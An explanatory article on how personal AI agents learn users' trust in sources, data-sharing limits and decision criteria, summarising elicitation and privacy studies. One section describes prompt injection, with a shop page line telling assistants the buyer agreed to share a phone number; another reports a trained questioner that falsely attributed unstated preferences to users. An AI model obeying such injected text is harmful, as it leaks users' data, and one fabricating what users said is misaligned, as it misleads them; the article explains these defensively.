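# How users teach personal AI agents which sources to trust, what data to share and how to decide

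## What users teach a personal agent and where the agent keeps it

A personal agent is an AI system that answers one person's questions and acts for them across their accounts. It reads email and calendars, drafts replies, fills shopping carts and deals with strangers who write in. It combines a large language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces text, with software that turns some of the model's output into actions such as sending a message or paying for an order. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot, which a user talks to, from an agent, which does things on the user's behalf.

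According to the chronology in *Gemini Spark* (2026), an entry in a personal wiki, Google came first among the large companies, announcing Gemini Spark in May 2026 and renaming it Task in October. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, and Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Hobbyists also run open-source agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent on their own machines. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than ten million people had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks (Shao, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*, 2026).

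A user has to teach a personal agent three kinds of preference. A new agent may have access to years of the user's email without having been told any of them. Trust in sources determines whose claims the agent gives extra weight, in general or on one subject. Data-sharing limits determine which third parties may have which pieces of the user's data. Decision criteria are the factors the user wants the agent to weigh in a choice, such as price or arrival time, and the importance or limit of each.

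Each kind needs three steps. Elicitation means getting the person to reveal the preference. Storage keeps it available for weeks or years. Revision changes it when the person's mind or circumstances change, or the agent had it wrong from the start.

Take an imagined user, Joan. She has given her agent three standing rules, instructions that she states once and expects it to follow from then on:

- The source rule: believe a consumer-testing group over shop reviews.
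- The phone rule: give my phone number only to medical offices.
- The fare rule: pay up to 15% more for a refundable ticket.

Under the fare rule, the agent should buy a refundable ticket whenever it costs at most 15% more than the basic fare. If the basic fare is $300, the limit is $345, so the agent buys the refundable ticket at $330 but chooses the basic one if the refundable ticket costs $360.

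Even so, the rule has a gap, because Joan did not say which basic fare she meant. Suppose the $300 fare is for the flight she wants, and another airline sells a basic seat that day for $280. With the $280 fare as the base, the ceiling drops to $322 and the $330 ticket exceeds it. Most one-sentence rules have gaps like this, and either the user or the agent has to fill them.

The rules also differ in how strictly they bind the agent. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents*, a guide for software developers, separates facts, which describe the situation, from hard constraints, which exclude options, and preferences, which rank the remaining options. The phone rule is a hard constraint. The source rule is a preference, since shop reviews still carry some weight when the testing group has not looked at a product. The fare rule combines a preference for refundable tickets with a hard limit on their price.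 None of the three rules gives the agent permission to buy or send anything, which has to be granted separately. AI Engineer gives the example of an assistant that remembers someone prefers afternoon meetings but still needs permission to send the invitation.

### Telling, asking and watching

Joan told her agent the rules outright. This is the quickest way to convey a figure like 15%. It works well for preferences the user already knows and can put into words, but badly for anything the user has never had to spell out.

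An agent can ask users for their preferences instead of waiting to be told. AI Engineer advises developers to start from the pending decision rather than an exhaustive questionnaire. An agent choosing between two fares, for example, would ask whether a refundable ticket is worth an extra $60 on this trip. Users then answer only concrete questions that affect a current decision.

Teaching an agent that learns by watching takes no extra effort, because the agent infers preferences from what the user does anyway. Researchers were building such programs long before language models. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes, 1993) described an assistant that observed and imitated a user's actions, took feedback when it acted wrongly, and learned from examples the user made up to train it.

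*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes Calendar Apprentice, a program that learned scheduling preferences by watching its users. A secretary had used it since June 1991 to manage a faculty member's meetings. As the user entered an appointment, the program suggested values for its fields, and the user could accept a suggestion or type over it. In one published case, the program suggested 60 minutes for a meeting and the user changed it to 30. The program learned from every correction, so nobody had to write and maintain scheduling rules by hand. The paper draws on about five user-years of experience, though from only a handful of people.

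That change from 60 minutes to 30 also shows the weakness of learning by watching. The agent can't tell from the correction alone whether the user wants all such meetings shorter or just had a short agenda for this one.

The same problem arises with Joan's fares. Suppose she had never stated the fare rule, and the agent had only seen her buy the refundable ticket at $330 and decline the one at $360. Any limit from 10% up to just under 20% would fit those two choices. Even that range assumes she decided on price, but she may have declined the $360 flight because it left at six in the morning. Asking her one question, whether she would pay $345, would cut the range in half.

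Users' behaviour also partly reflects earlier suggestions. AI Engineer cites 2018 simulations by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt in which recommendation systems that learned from choices they had already influenced made people's consumption more alike without making it more useful to them. A user may also accept the first adequate hotel only because they are tired of looking.

The same ambiguity arises at the revision step. Suppose Joan tells her agent to take the refundable ticket at $360. She may be making an exception for a trip she expects to cancel. She may have grown more cautious about travel in general, which AI Engineer calls preference drift. Or the agent may have recorded 15% when she said 50%. The agent should keep the stored rule if this is an exception, replace it if her preference has drifted, and check the decisions it has already made if it recorded the rule wrongly. The guide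 therefore recommends distinguishing "fix this result" from "do this from now on", and asking the user when two instructions truly conflict instead of automatically following the newest one.

### Where a preference can live

An agent can keep a user's preference in six places. The context window is the limited text a model can take into account at one time. Memory is text that software stores outside that window and puts back into it in later conversations. An instruction file is a document, usually written by the user, that the software loads at the start of each session. A permission setting determines which actions the surrounding program allows, refuses or holds for approval. A rule checker is separate code that inspects each action before it happens. The sixth place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input.

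The places where an agent keeps what users teach it differ most in what happens when the model makes a mistake. For example, the model might overlook the phone rule and try to send Joan's number to a shop.

| Where the phone rule is | What happens |
|---|---|
| Context window | The number goes out. |
| Memory | The number goes out. If the stored note is wrong, the error comes back in later conversations until someone corrects the note. |
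| Instruction file | The number goes out, though Joan can check and sharpen her wording afterwards. |
| Permission setting | If the setting requires approval for messages, the program stops and shows Joan the message. |
| Rule checker | The code looks for the shop on a list of medical offices, does not find it, and blocks the message. |
| Model's weights | The number goes out, and Joan has no line of text to correct. |

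According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, starts with a fresh context window. Two things carry knowledge over: instruction files that the user writes, and notes that the model writes for itself from the user's corrections. Anthropic describes both as "context, not enforced configuration", and adds that the model follows specific and concise instructions more consistently. Writing a clear instruction therefore makes the model more likely to follow it, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

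Permission settings work differently, because the program enforces them whatever the model produces. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an allow rule lets an action through, an ask rule requires confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the action. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so an allow rule cannot override a deny rule. Developers can also add their own checks, called hooks. A hook can block an action, but the deny and ask rules still apply to any action it approves.

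Few preferences can be enforced by a permission setting or a checker. A permission setting typically governs a tool, such as sending email, so it usually can't distinguish a clinic from a shoe shop. A checker can do so only if someone supplies a reliable list of medical offices. If it relies on the model's description of the recipient instead, it will repeat the model's mistakes. The fare rule suits a checker best because it requires only two prices and one multiplication, but the prices should come from the airline, not from the model's summary of the airline's page. The source rule hardly suits a checker at all, because an agent that gives too much weight to shop reviews may recommend a worse kettle without taking any forbidden action that a program could block. That preference has to stay in text or in the weights and depend on the model's judgement.

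One advantage of text is that people can read it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes memory for ordinary users as a list of short files that they can open, edit or delete. The model adds to these files during a chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the model has that information in the next conversation without being asked to remember it. Saving information automatically also introduces a new kind of error. AI Engineer recounts a case in which a user considered Thailand and Turkey for a holiday and went only to Thailand, but the assistant's memory recorded both trips as taken. If the notes are readable, the user can at least find such a mistake.

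Changing a model's weights for one person is possible but seldom necessary. AI Engineer points out that fetching a preference and adding it to the next request changes the model's input while leaving the model itself unchanged.

### Instructions and other people's text

Another drawback of keeping rules as text is that a language model receives Joan's rules in the same stream as everything else: her current request, notes from memory, the email it is reading and the web page it has just opened. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the user's words priority, but the trained models do not always do so.

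Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which is text from a third party that a model mistakes for an instruction from its user. A shop might add a line to its product page telling AI assistants that the buyer has agreed to leave a phone number for delivery. A person would skip over the line or never see it, but the model may treat it as Joan's instruction and send the number. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* defines prompt injection more broadly, as any attempt to elicit an unintended or harmful response. This includes content that an attacker shares with a user, who then unknowingly includes it in a prompt.

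Prompt injection is a different problem from ordinary deception, though the two are easy to confuse. If a shop posts fake reviews, Joan's source rule protects her, because under it the agent should give those reviews less weight than a laboratory test. If the shop's page contains an instruction to the agent, a rule about which sources to believe doesn't settle who may direct the agent. Joan wants her agent to believe the consumer-testing group's findings, but even that group has no authority to tell the agent to buy something. The agent has to use trusted sources only for information and never take instructions from them as it would from Joan.

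Google does not promise to stop these attacks. According to *Gemini Spark*, Google tells users of Task that "safeguards don't guarantee protection" and that the agent may make purchases or share data unexpectedly. In *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google advises people not to type payment details into a task or schedule tasks they find sensitive. This advice is prudent, but following it rules out much of what people want a personal agent to do.

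### What a data-sharing rule leaves out

The phone rule has gaps that show up when a real request arrives. The theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, offers a way to find them. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting, so privacy is not the same as secrecy. Describing a flow requires five parameters: what data, about whom, from whom, to whom, and on what terms.

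Suppose a dermatologist's office needs a phone number to confirm Joan's appointment, and her agent sends it. This data flow has five parts: the type of data (a phone number), the person it is about (Joan), the sender (her agent, acting for her), the recipient (the office) and the terms (staff will use the number to reach her about her care and will not pass it on). Changing even one of these may make the flow improper. For example, the office might ask for her sister's number or Joan's home address, or it might want Joan's number for a partner's advertising list.

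Joan's rule covers the data, the person it is about and the recipient, but not the terms of sharing. An agent that applied it literally would give her number to a medical office that was collecting it for the advertising list. It would also refuse a courier delivering her medicine, though Joan would probably want the courier to have the number. A well-formed data-sharing request states the third party's purpose, which gives the agent some of the missing information, but the agent still has to decide whether to believe the stated purpose.

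### Why the agent cannot simply ask every time

For the courier, the obvious choice is for the agent to escalate the decision to Joan. This works once or twice a week, but escalating every uncertain case causes approval fatigue, where people who are asked too often start approving requests without reading them. AI Engineer warns that repeated prompts can encourage this, and course slides from UT Austin trace "prompt fatigue" to the settings that determine which actions pause for a human.

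Current products ask users for many approvals. *Gemini Spark* reports that Google's agent requests a review before it sends messages, changes data, buys things, submits web forms or signs in with a Google account, and that a user can have fifteen tasks running at once. If each task includes just two of these steps, the user has to review thirty requests. A user who approves them all by reflex gives a form containing her phone number no more attention than the rest, so the permission setting fails to catch the model's error.

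The UT Austin slides therefore treat what an agent can access and when it must ask for approval as separate settings, and recommend configuring each deliberately, once. Firm limits on access hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing, and they don't take up the user's attention. AI Engineer suggests tying each remaining approval to the exact action the user reviewed. If Joan agrees to send a draft to one colleague, her approval would not cover sending it to a mailing list.

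Standing rules reduce the number of questions an agent asks, but people lose track of what they have granted. The guide describes a 2022 study by Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, in which 23 pairs of participants used a simulated voice assistant that offered help unprompted. Some participants misunderstood what a permission covered or assumed that a continuing rule would expire by itself. During the sessions, only a minority used the assistant's feature for reviewing permissions.

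## Asking questions to learn how a user decides

One question could fill the gap in Joan's fare rule. But an agent that knows nothing about how she chooses flights has to work out which questions are worth asking before she loses patience. In 2023 researchers had a language model write its own questions. In 2024 they used a probability calculation to choose the questions, and by 2026 they were combining a user's answers with data on other people's preferences.

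### Letting a language model run the interview

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, interview people for five minutes and predict their decisions. At each turn, GPT-4 received a description of the task, the conversation so far and an instruction to write the most informative next question. After the interview, participants answered yes or no to a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate the probability that each person had said yes to each case.

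The researchers used three tasks: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 asked each participant only one kind of question:

- Examples to label: the model invents a concrete case, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine", and the user says whether they would read it.
- Yes-or-no questions: the model asks about a general preference, such as whether the user enjoys articles on health and wellness.
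- Open-ended questions: the model asks, for instance, which hobbies the user has and what they like about them.

For comparison, another group had five minutes to write their own instructions. On the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles, which the software picked at random or from a spread of topics. The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of task and method.

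Yes-or-no questions were the most dependable, leading to better predictions than users' own instructions on all three tasks, though the sample was too small to confirm the difference on the moral task. Open-ended questions did best on articles, significantly better than having users label existing articles. For email addresses, only asking users to judge invented examples gave a statistically significant improvement over no interview. That makes sense, because someone who has never thought about plus signs in an address can still say whether a particular address looks wrong.

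On the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with users' written instructions than with no information, although the difference may be noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People also overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, participants in the article task rated their coverage at an average of 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. Participants generally found the interviews less demanding than writing instructions, especially interviews with yes-or-no questions or examples to label.

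### A model of how someone weighs criteria

GPT-4 had to judge from the transcript how much each criterion mattered. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, used an explicit model of choice instead. It describes each option by a list of numbers x, one for each feature, and the user by a list of weights w, which say how much each feature counts. The probability that the user picks option A over option B is

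P(A over B) = sigmoid(w·(xA − xB)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The dot means the program multiplies each difference between the options by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function turns that total into a probability. A total of zero gives 50%, and a large positive total gives nearly 100%.

Suppose Joan's weights are −2 for every $100 of price and −1 for every hour of travel. Flight A costs $300 and takes six hours, while flight B costs $400 and takes three. Compared with B, A gains 2 points for being $100 cheaper and loses 3 for being three hours longer, for a net score of −1. Since sigmoid(−1) is about 0.27, the model predicts a 27% chance that Joan will choose A. The ratio of the weights implies she would pay $50 to save an hour. Doubling both weights doesn't change that exchange rate, but it lowers the chance of choosing A to 12%, which describes someone who chooses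 more consistently.

This model can't represent a firm limit, because a large enough advantage on one criterion can make up for any disadvantage on another. A very short flight could justify any price, so Joan's 15% ceiling has to remain a separate hard constraint.

### Measuring what a question would reveal

The agent doesn't know Joan's weights at the start, so it keeps many possible sets of weights and a probability for each. The answer to a good question should narrow these down. Expected information gain measures this as the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after the answer. Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For possibilities with probabilities p, the uncertainty is the sum of −p × log2(p).

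In the simplest case, Joan puts either price or time first, and the agent considers both equally likely, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. It asks her to choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. We assume that people answer such questions truthfully 90% of the time.

If she picks the cheap flight, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she puts price first: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 × log2(0.9) − 0.1 × log2(0.1), or 0.469 bits. Picking the fast flight would leave the same uncertainty, with the probabilities reversed. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Asking whether she likes a window seat gains 0 bits if price-first and time-first travellers are equally likely to say yes. A second question like the flight question would gain only about 0.21 bits, even if errors in her two answers are independent.

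Handa and colleagues built this calculation into a system called OPEN, which works in six steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and lists ten features that may matter, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. GPT-4 ranks the features by likely importance. The program then draws many possible sets of weights, letting the weights of the top features vary most.
3. The program considers comparisons between two options with two features each. Ten features allow 45 such options and 990 different pairs of them. It picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
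4. GPT-4 turns that pair into a question in plain language and writes an example article for each side.
5. The user picks a side. The program raises the probability of the weights that fit the answer, then returns to step 3.
6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 scores both on the ten features and the program applies the weights it has learned.

The researchers tested OPEN on 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles, with 39 to 48 people in each condition. Methods scored higher if they became accurate quickly during a five-minute interview, and OPEN scored higher than every alternative. Its questions worked better than comparisons that GPT-4 picked by itself, and its weights predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. People who read raw lists of features instead of plain language did significantly worse. One participant in the open-ended version complained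 that the chatbot ignored much of their input "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

A weakness of OPEN is that the ten features are fixed at the start. If GPT-4 leaves layovers off the list for flights, no number of questions will reveal that Joan hates them.

### Why not ask for the weights directly?

Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted participants' choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. A ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another. Even if Joan truthfully says that time matters more to her than price, the agent still doesn't know whether she would pay $20 or $200 to save an hour.

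*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions with choices more directly. Its 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, received a participant's choices, and another received the instructions. Both then predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. With only two of the choices, the model predicted as well as it did with the instructions.

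Instructions that an AI system wrote did about as well as the choices, so written instructions can work, but people find good ones hard to write. About half of people communicated better through choices, a quarter through instructions and a quarter equally well through both. They were bad at telling which group they belonged to, and when they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the better one no more often than chance.

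The gap of three percentage points is small, and lotteries suit learning from choices unusually well because the agent can see everything that distinguishes one lottery from another. By contrast, it may not know why Joan declined a flight. People are bad at judging which method suits them, so an agent would do better to use both than to make the user pick one.

Another weakness of questionnaires about general priorities is that they cover only what their designers thought of. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 models. Features not covered by the survey, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the researchers' measures of the seven qualities in the response text.

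### Using what other people prefer

OPEN learns about each user from scratch. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people's preferences tend to be correlated. Its system, CAPE, learns how people want things explained, not which flights they would buy. The same method could be used to learn decision criteria if someone had collected data on many travellers.

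CAPE first uses a set of complete preference profiles to learn a simple linear formula that predicts each preference from the others. When a new user arrives, it picks a preference to ask about, records the answer and updates its predictions for the rest. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes the profile to a language model that writes the response. In one example, a user who strongly wants a conversational tone gets a follow-up question about humour, while one who strongly dislikes it gets a question about formal definitions.

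The researchers tested CAPE on simulated users, which are language models that play people with assigned preferences. The preferences came from *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark that records which way a user leans on each quality and how much it matters to them. The tests covered four subjects, with 100 problems in each and 50 simulated users per problem. Each user cared about only two to four of the 20 to 30 qualities that might be relevant.

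The table gives results as percentages, with 0 for a generic response and 100 for a response from a model that knows the user's full profile. CAPE has about 12,000 parameters, while the rival questioner is a language model with eight billion. The researchers trained the rival by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the questions it tried led to a final response that suited the user.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
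|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Assuming that everyone has average preferences (the top row) scores 75.5% without asking any questions, so CAPE's five questions add only about five points. This baseline is a harder test than the comparison the paper emphasises, between 80.8% and 68.5%. The reinforcement-learning model did worse than this baseline in three of the four subjects. In mathematics, the exception, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

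CAPE's choice of questions also mattered little. Random questions scored within 0.01 of the best selection method on a five-point scale, and five well-chosen questions helped about as much as six random ones. Most of the benefit came from what CAPE inferred from the answers. But choosing questions carefully clearly helped in OPEN, probably because OPEN starts with no information about which preferences go together, so it can infer little about a user's preferences on politics from an answer about science articles.

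Both systems usually look only one question ahead. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead searches through possible sequences of questions and answers, and this method reduced uncertainty faster than the alternatives in computer experiments. Bose and colleagues expect planning ahead to add little in their setting, because almost any answer gives CAPE some information about the other preferences. Wang and colleagues also point out that people give inconsistent answers, which is a problem for all these systems. An agent that rules out every set of weights that conflicts with an answer can discard the right one after a single mistaken answer. If it only lowers their probability, later answers can correct the mistake.

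When an agent learns from other people, it wrongly attributes their preferences to unusual users. If most travellers who want cheap fares also accept long layovers, the agent will assume that Joan does too. Bose and colleagues warn that such correlations can carry social biases and recommend that systems disclose what they have inferred and let users correct it. A personal agent could do this by labelling each stored preference as something the user said or the agent guessed.

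### Simulated users are easier to interview

It is uncertain whether CAPE would do as well with real people. *PrefDisco*'s developers checked their simulated users against human judgements, but two other studies give reasons for doubt. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start, objected less when a conversation went wrong and often gave higher ratings.

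*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. That is more than CAPE's lead over asking no questions. Simulated users also made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones.

Bose and colleagues trained one version of the reinforcement-learning model with a cooperative simulated user that elaborated on its answers. The model learned to begin its questions with phrases like "You mentioned", followed by preferences the user had never expressed. The simulated user went along with this, though a real person would probably have objected.

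For their main tests they therefore used simulated users that answered briefly and volunteered nothing. This removes the excessive helpfulness, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce the way real people are inconsistent and change their minds. Simulation is still useful for ruling out bad methods cheaply. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that simulated people ranked the questioning methods much as real participants did for articles and email addresses, though not for moral questions.

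### Preferences that form during the interview

The choice model assumes that Joan already has weights and that questions only uncover them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises evidence against this assumption that psychologists have collected since the 1970s. People may choose A over B and then rate B higher. They respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. The order of the options also affects their choices.

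An agent could easily run into this with Joan's fares. It might ask whether she would pay $60 more for a ticket she can cancel, or whether she would give up the right to cancel if it saved her $60. The choice is the same, but she may well say no to both. Expected information gain doesn't help here, because the agent's uncertainty falls by the same amount whether she already had the preference or the question created it.

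Li and colleagues checked whether their interviews had changed people's minds by comparing, for each test case, the share of interviewed participants who said yes with the share among those who had written instructions. They found no difference. This is only slightly reassuring, because the shares could stay the same if the interview pushed some people towards yes and others towards no. Writing the instructions may also change what people think, and the study did not test interviews that try to sell people something.

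*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences. Someone buying their first hiking boots can't say how deep the tread should be if they don't know that it affects which ground is safe to walk on. The paper borrows three categories of features from economics. Users can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as the agent asks. They need to see examples before they can state one about an experience feature, and they need an explanation first for a credence feature.

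They tested this on 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of the ten features. Participants could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples, and in 75% after an explanation. Different people needed help with different features, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list. But they counted any written preference as a success, and didn't check whether participants still held it a week later or would have liked the sweater.

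The same researchers then tested five leading models on simulated shoppers who started with few preferences. No model led the shopper to the right item more than 56% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 94.3% of cases when it received all the preferences at the start, but after five turns of conversation the shopper picked it only 27.6% of the time. The models were good at searching, but they failed mainly because they taught shoppers too little to recognise the right item and because their reports omitted or misdescribed important features.

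So when the agent asks about an unfamiliar criterion, it should include examples or a short explanation, even though either may influence the answer. It can limit that influence by showing options that differ in both directions and by asking about important trade-offs in both wordings. If Joan's two answers conflict, she has no settled preference yet, and the agent shouldn't store one as a standing rule.

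In a user study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), people preferred questions about general attributes while their wishes were vague, and questions about particular items once they had a clearer idea of what they wanted. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that reactions to being asked varied more between people than between tasks. Its follow-up study had only three participants and lasted three days, so we don't yet know how these reactions change over months.

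### When to ask and when to act

Every question takes some of the attention that the user also needs for approval requests. Expected information gain doesn't account for this, or for whether the answer would change the decision. Suppose one flight is both cheaper and faster than all the others. Asking Joan whether she puts price or time first would still gain 0.531 bits, but she would want the same flight either way.

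Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the agent estimate how much better its decision would be after an answer:

net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. It stops asking and acts as soon as no question has a positive net value.

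If the two possibilities are again equally likely and the right flight is worth $60 more to Joan than the wrong one, guessing gains her $30 on average. An answer that is right 90% of the time raises this to $54, so the question is worth $24. If answering takes $2 worth of her attention, the agent should ask. If the right flight is worth only $3 more, the question improves the result by just $1.20, so the agent should book without asking. The information gain is 0.531 bits in both cases.

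Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The main competing method kept asking questions until the model's confidence reached a threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each task and cost. The new method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

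It did less well when the penalty for each question was higher. In the guessing games with Gemini, it led the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against the best alternative's 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. It was still asking too many questions, the error most likely to annoy a busy user. The calculation also applies the same penalty to every question, though the tenth interruption of the day is surely worse than the first. Somebody also has to supply the numbers, and Joan is unlikely to tell her agent what a minute of her attention is worth.

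Instead of asking a question, an agent can often act and let the user correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that includes this option when calculating whether to ask. REVOIR generates several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a question and the user's correction of a finished result, and compares the value of the two after subtracting the burden of each. On ambiguous factual questions where the user could correct the answer, it was the only method tested that reduced the total number of clarifying questions and corrections.

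REVOIR also did well at simulated cooking tasks, in which the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, and it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR.

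More reasoning doesn't replace this calculation. When the researchers let ordinary reasoning models think for longer, the models asked fewer questions and seemed to spend the extra effort polishing their answers. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models also tend to ask safe, generic questions unless a signal rewards them for reducing uncertainty. Its remedy is to have the agent ask only when a missing detail has made an action fail and the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

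REVOIR's users were simulated too, and it looks only one step ahead. Its advantage from corrections also depends on their being easy to make and able to undo the mistake. Joan can easily change a draft itinerary, so her agent can guess and let her correct it. But the agent should ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket or sends her phone number to a stranger, because a later correction can't get the money or the number back.

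## Learning data-sharing limits from answers to scenarios

Joan needs to teach her agent her limits on sharing before a stranger asks for her data. Her phone rule doesn't help when a hotel asks for a passport scan or a friend's agent asks where she is on Thursday. She could write more rules, but only for cases she thinks of in advance. Researchers have instead shown people imagined requests, recorded what each person would allow and used those answers to predict the person's other decisions. A precedent is an earlier decision that an agent uses to decide a new case.

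### Marking where the limit lies

People rarely want their agent to share everything or nothing. Joan may not mind her agent telling a plumber that she is out at an appointment, but she may object if it adds that a dermatologist is checking a mole. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore had people judge finished messages instead of writing rules. They took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of situations in which sharing information would break ordinary privacy norms. For each scenario, OpenAI's o3 model wrote nine messages, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identification.

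In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of Emily, who has survived violence from her partner. The vaguest message reads "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." Another uses Emily's name instead of "a friend of mine". The most revealing names her and says where she jogs each morning, which support organisation she visited and that she has had her first therapy session.

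Participants saw the nine messages in random order and answered yes or no to each, so their answers show where sharing stops being acceptable. Each of the 169 participants, all in the United States, took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about, and kept that role throughout. Some imagined that the sender wrote the message, and others that the sender's AI assistant sent it automatically. Most judged ten scenarios, for a total of 1,650 sets of nine answers.

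Participants accepted some messages and rejected others in 72% of these sets, rejected all nine in 13%, and accepted all nine in 15%. A rule that either allows or bans a topic would therefore misrepresent most of these limits.

Having an AI assistant write the message didn't make people significantly stricter overall, but it made them care more about names and other identifying details. When senders imagined writing about themselves, being identified made no clear difference to whether they accepted a message, but it did when their assistant was writing. In a follow-up analysis, senders were about 24 percentage points less likely to accept a vague or moderately detailed message that named them if an assistant sent it.

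When a message was about a third person, recipients accepted named versions 13 to 15 points less often from an assistant than from a human, but accepted detailed anonymous versions 14 to 16 points more often. Each participant judged either human or AI messages, so these figures compare different groups of people. They still suggest a risk for agents that learn by watching, because Joan's sent mail shows what she discloses when she writes herself, which may be more than she wants an assistant to disclose for her.

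General statements about privacy were of limited use. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about their need for privacy were not significantly less accepting overall. For messages about other people, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that high scorers accepted fully identifying versions 15% of the time, against 25% for low scorers, but the two groups accepted anonymous versions about equally often (72% and 71%). If Joan says that she is a private person, her agent can conclude that it should leave out names, but not much else.

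People were also only moderately consistent. One person's answers in two different scenarios matched on 64% of the messages on average, and two people's answers to the same scenario matched on 59%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can predict these answers. They gave 12 models a participant's answers to six earlier scenarios, 54 yes-or-no judgements in all, and had them predict that person's nine answers to a new one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, with 72% right, up from 62% without any earlier answers. When the researchers removed the text of the earlier scenarios, leaving only the yeses and noes, accuracy fell to 66%. An agent should therefore store what each request was about along with the user's answer.

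Some errors came from the models' assumptions about what is proper. In one scenario, a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. GPT-5.4 predicted that one participant would reject all nine versions of this scenario because coaches have a duty of confidentiality, but the participant had accepted them all.

### Training an imagined assistant

These scenarios all break privacy norms, so we can learn little from them about routine requests. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied more ordinary tasks in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They recruited 205 people in the United States, discarded two invalid responses and asked the rest to train a futuristic personal assistant.

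Each participant answered 20 questions in which the assistant requested data for a task, such as retrieving last year's tax filing. For each piece of data, they could tell the assistant to always share it, share it this time but ask again, withhold it this time but ask again, or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need. Every question included a warning that the assistant or its tools might request unnecessary data.

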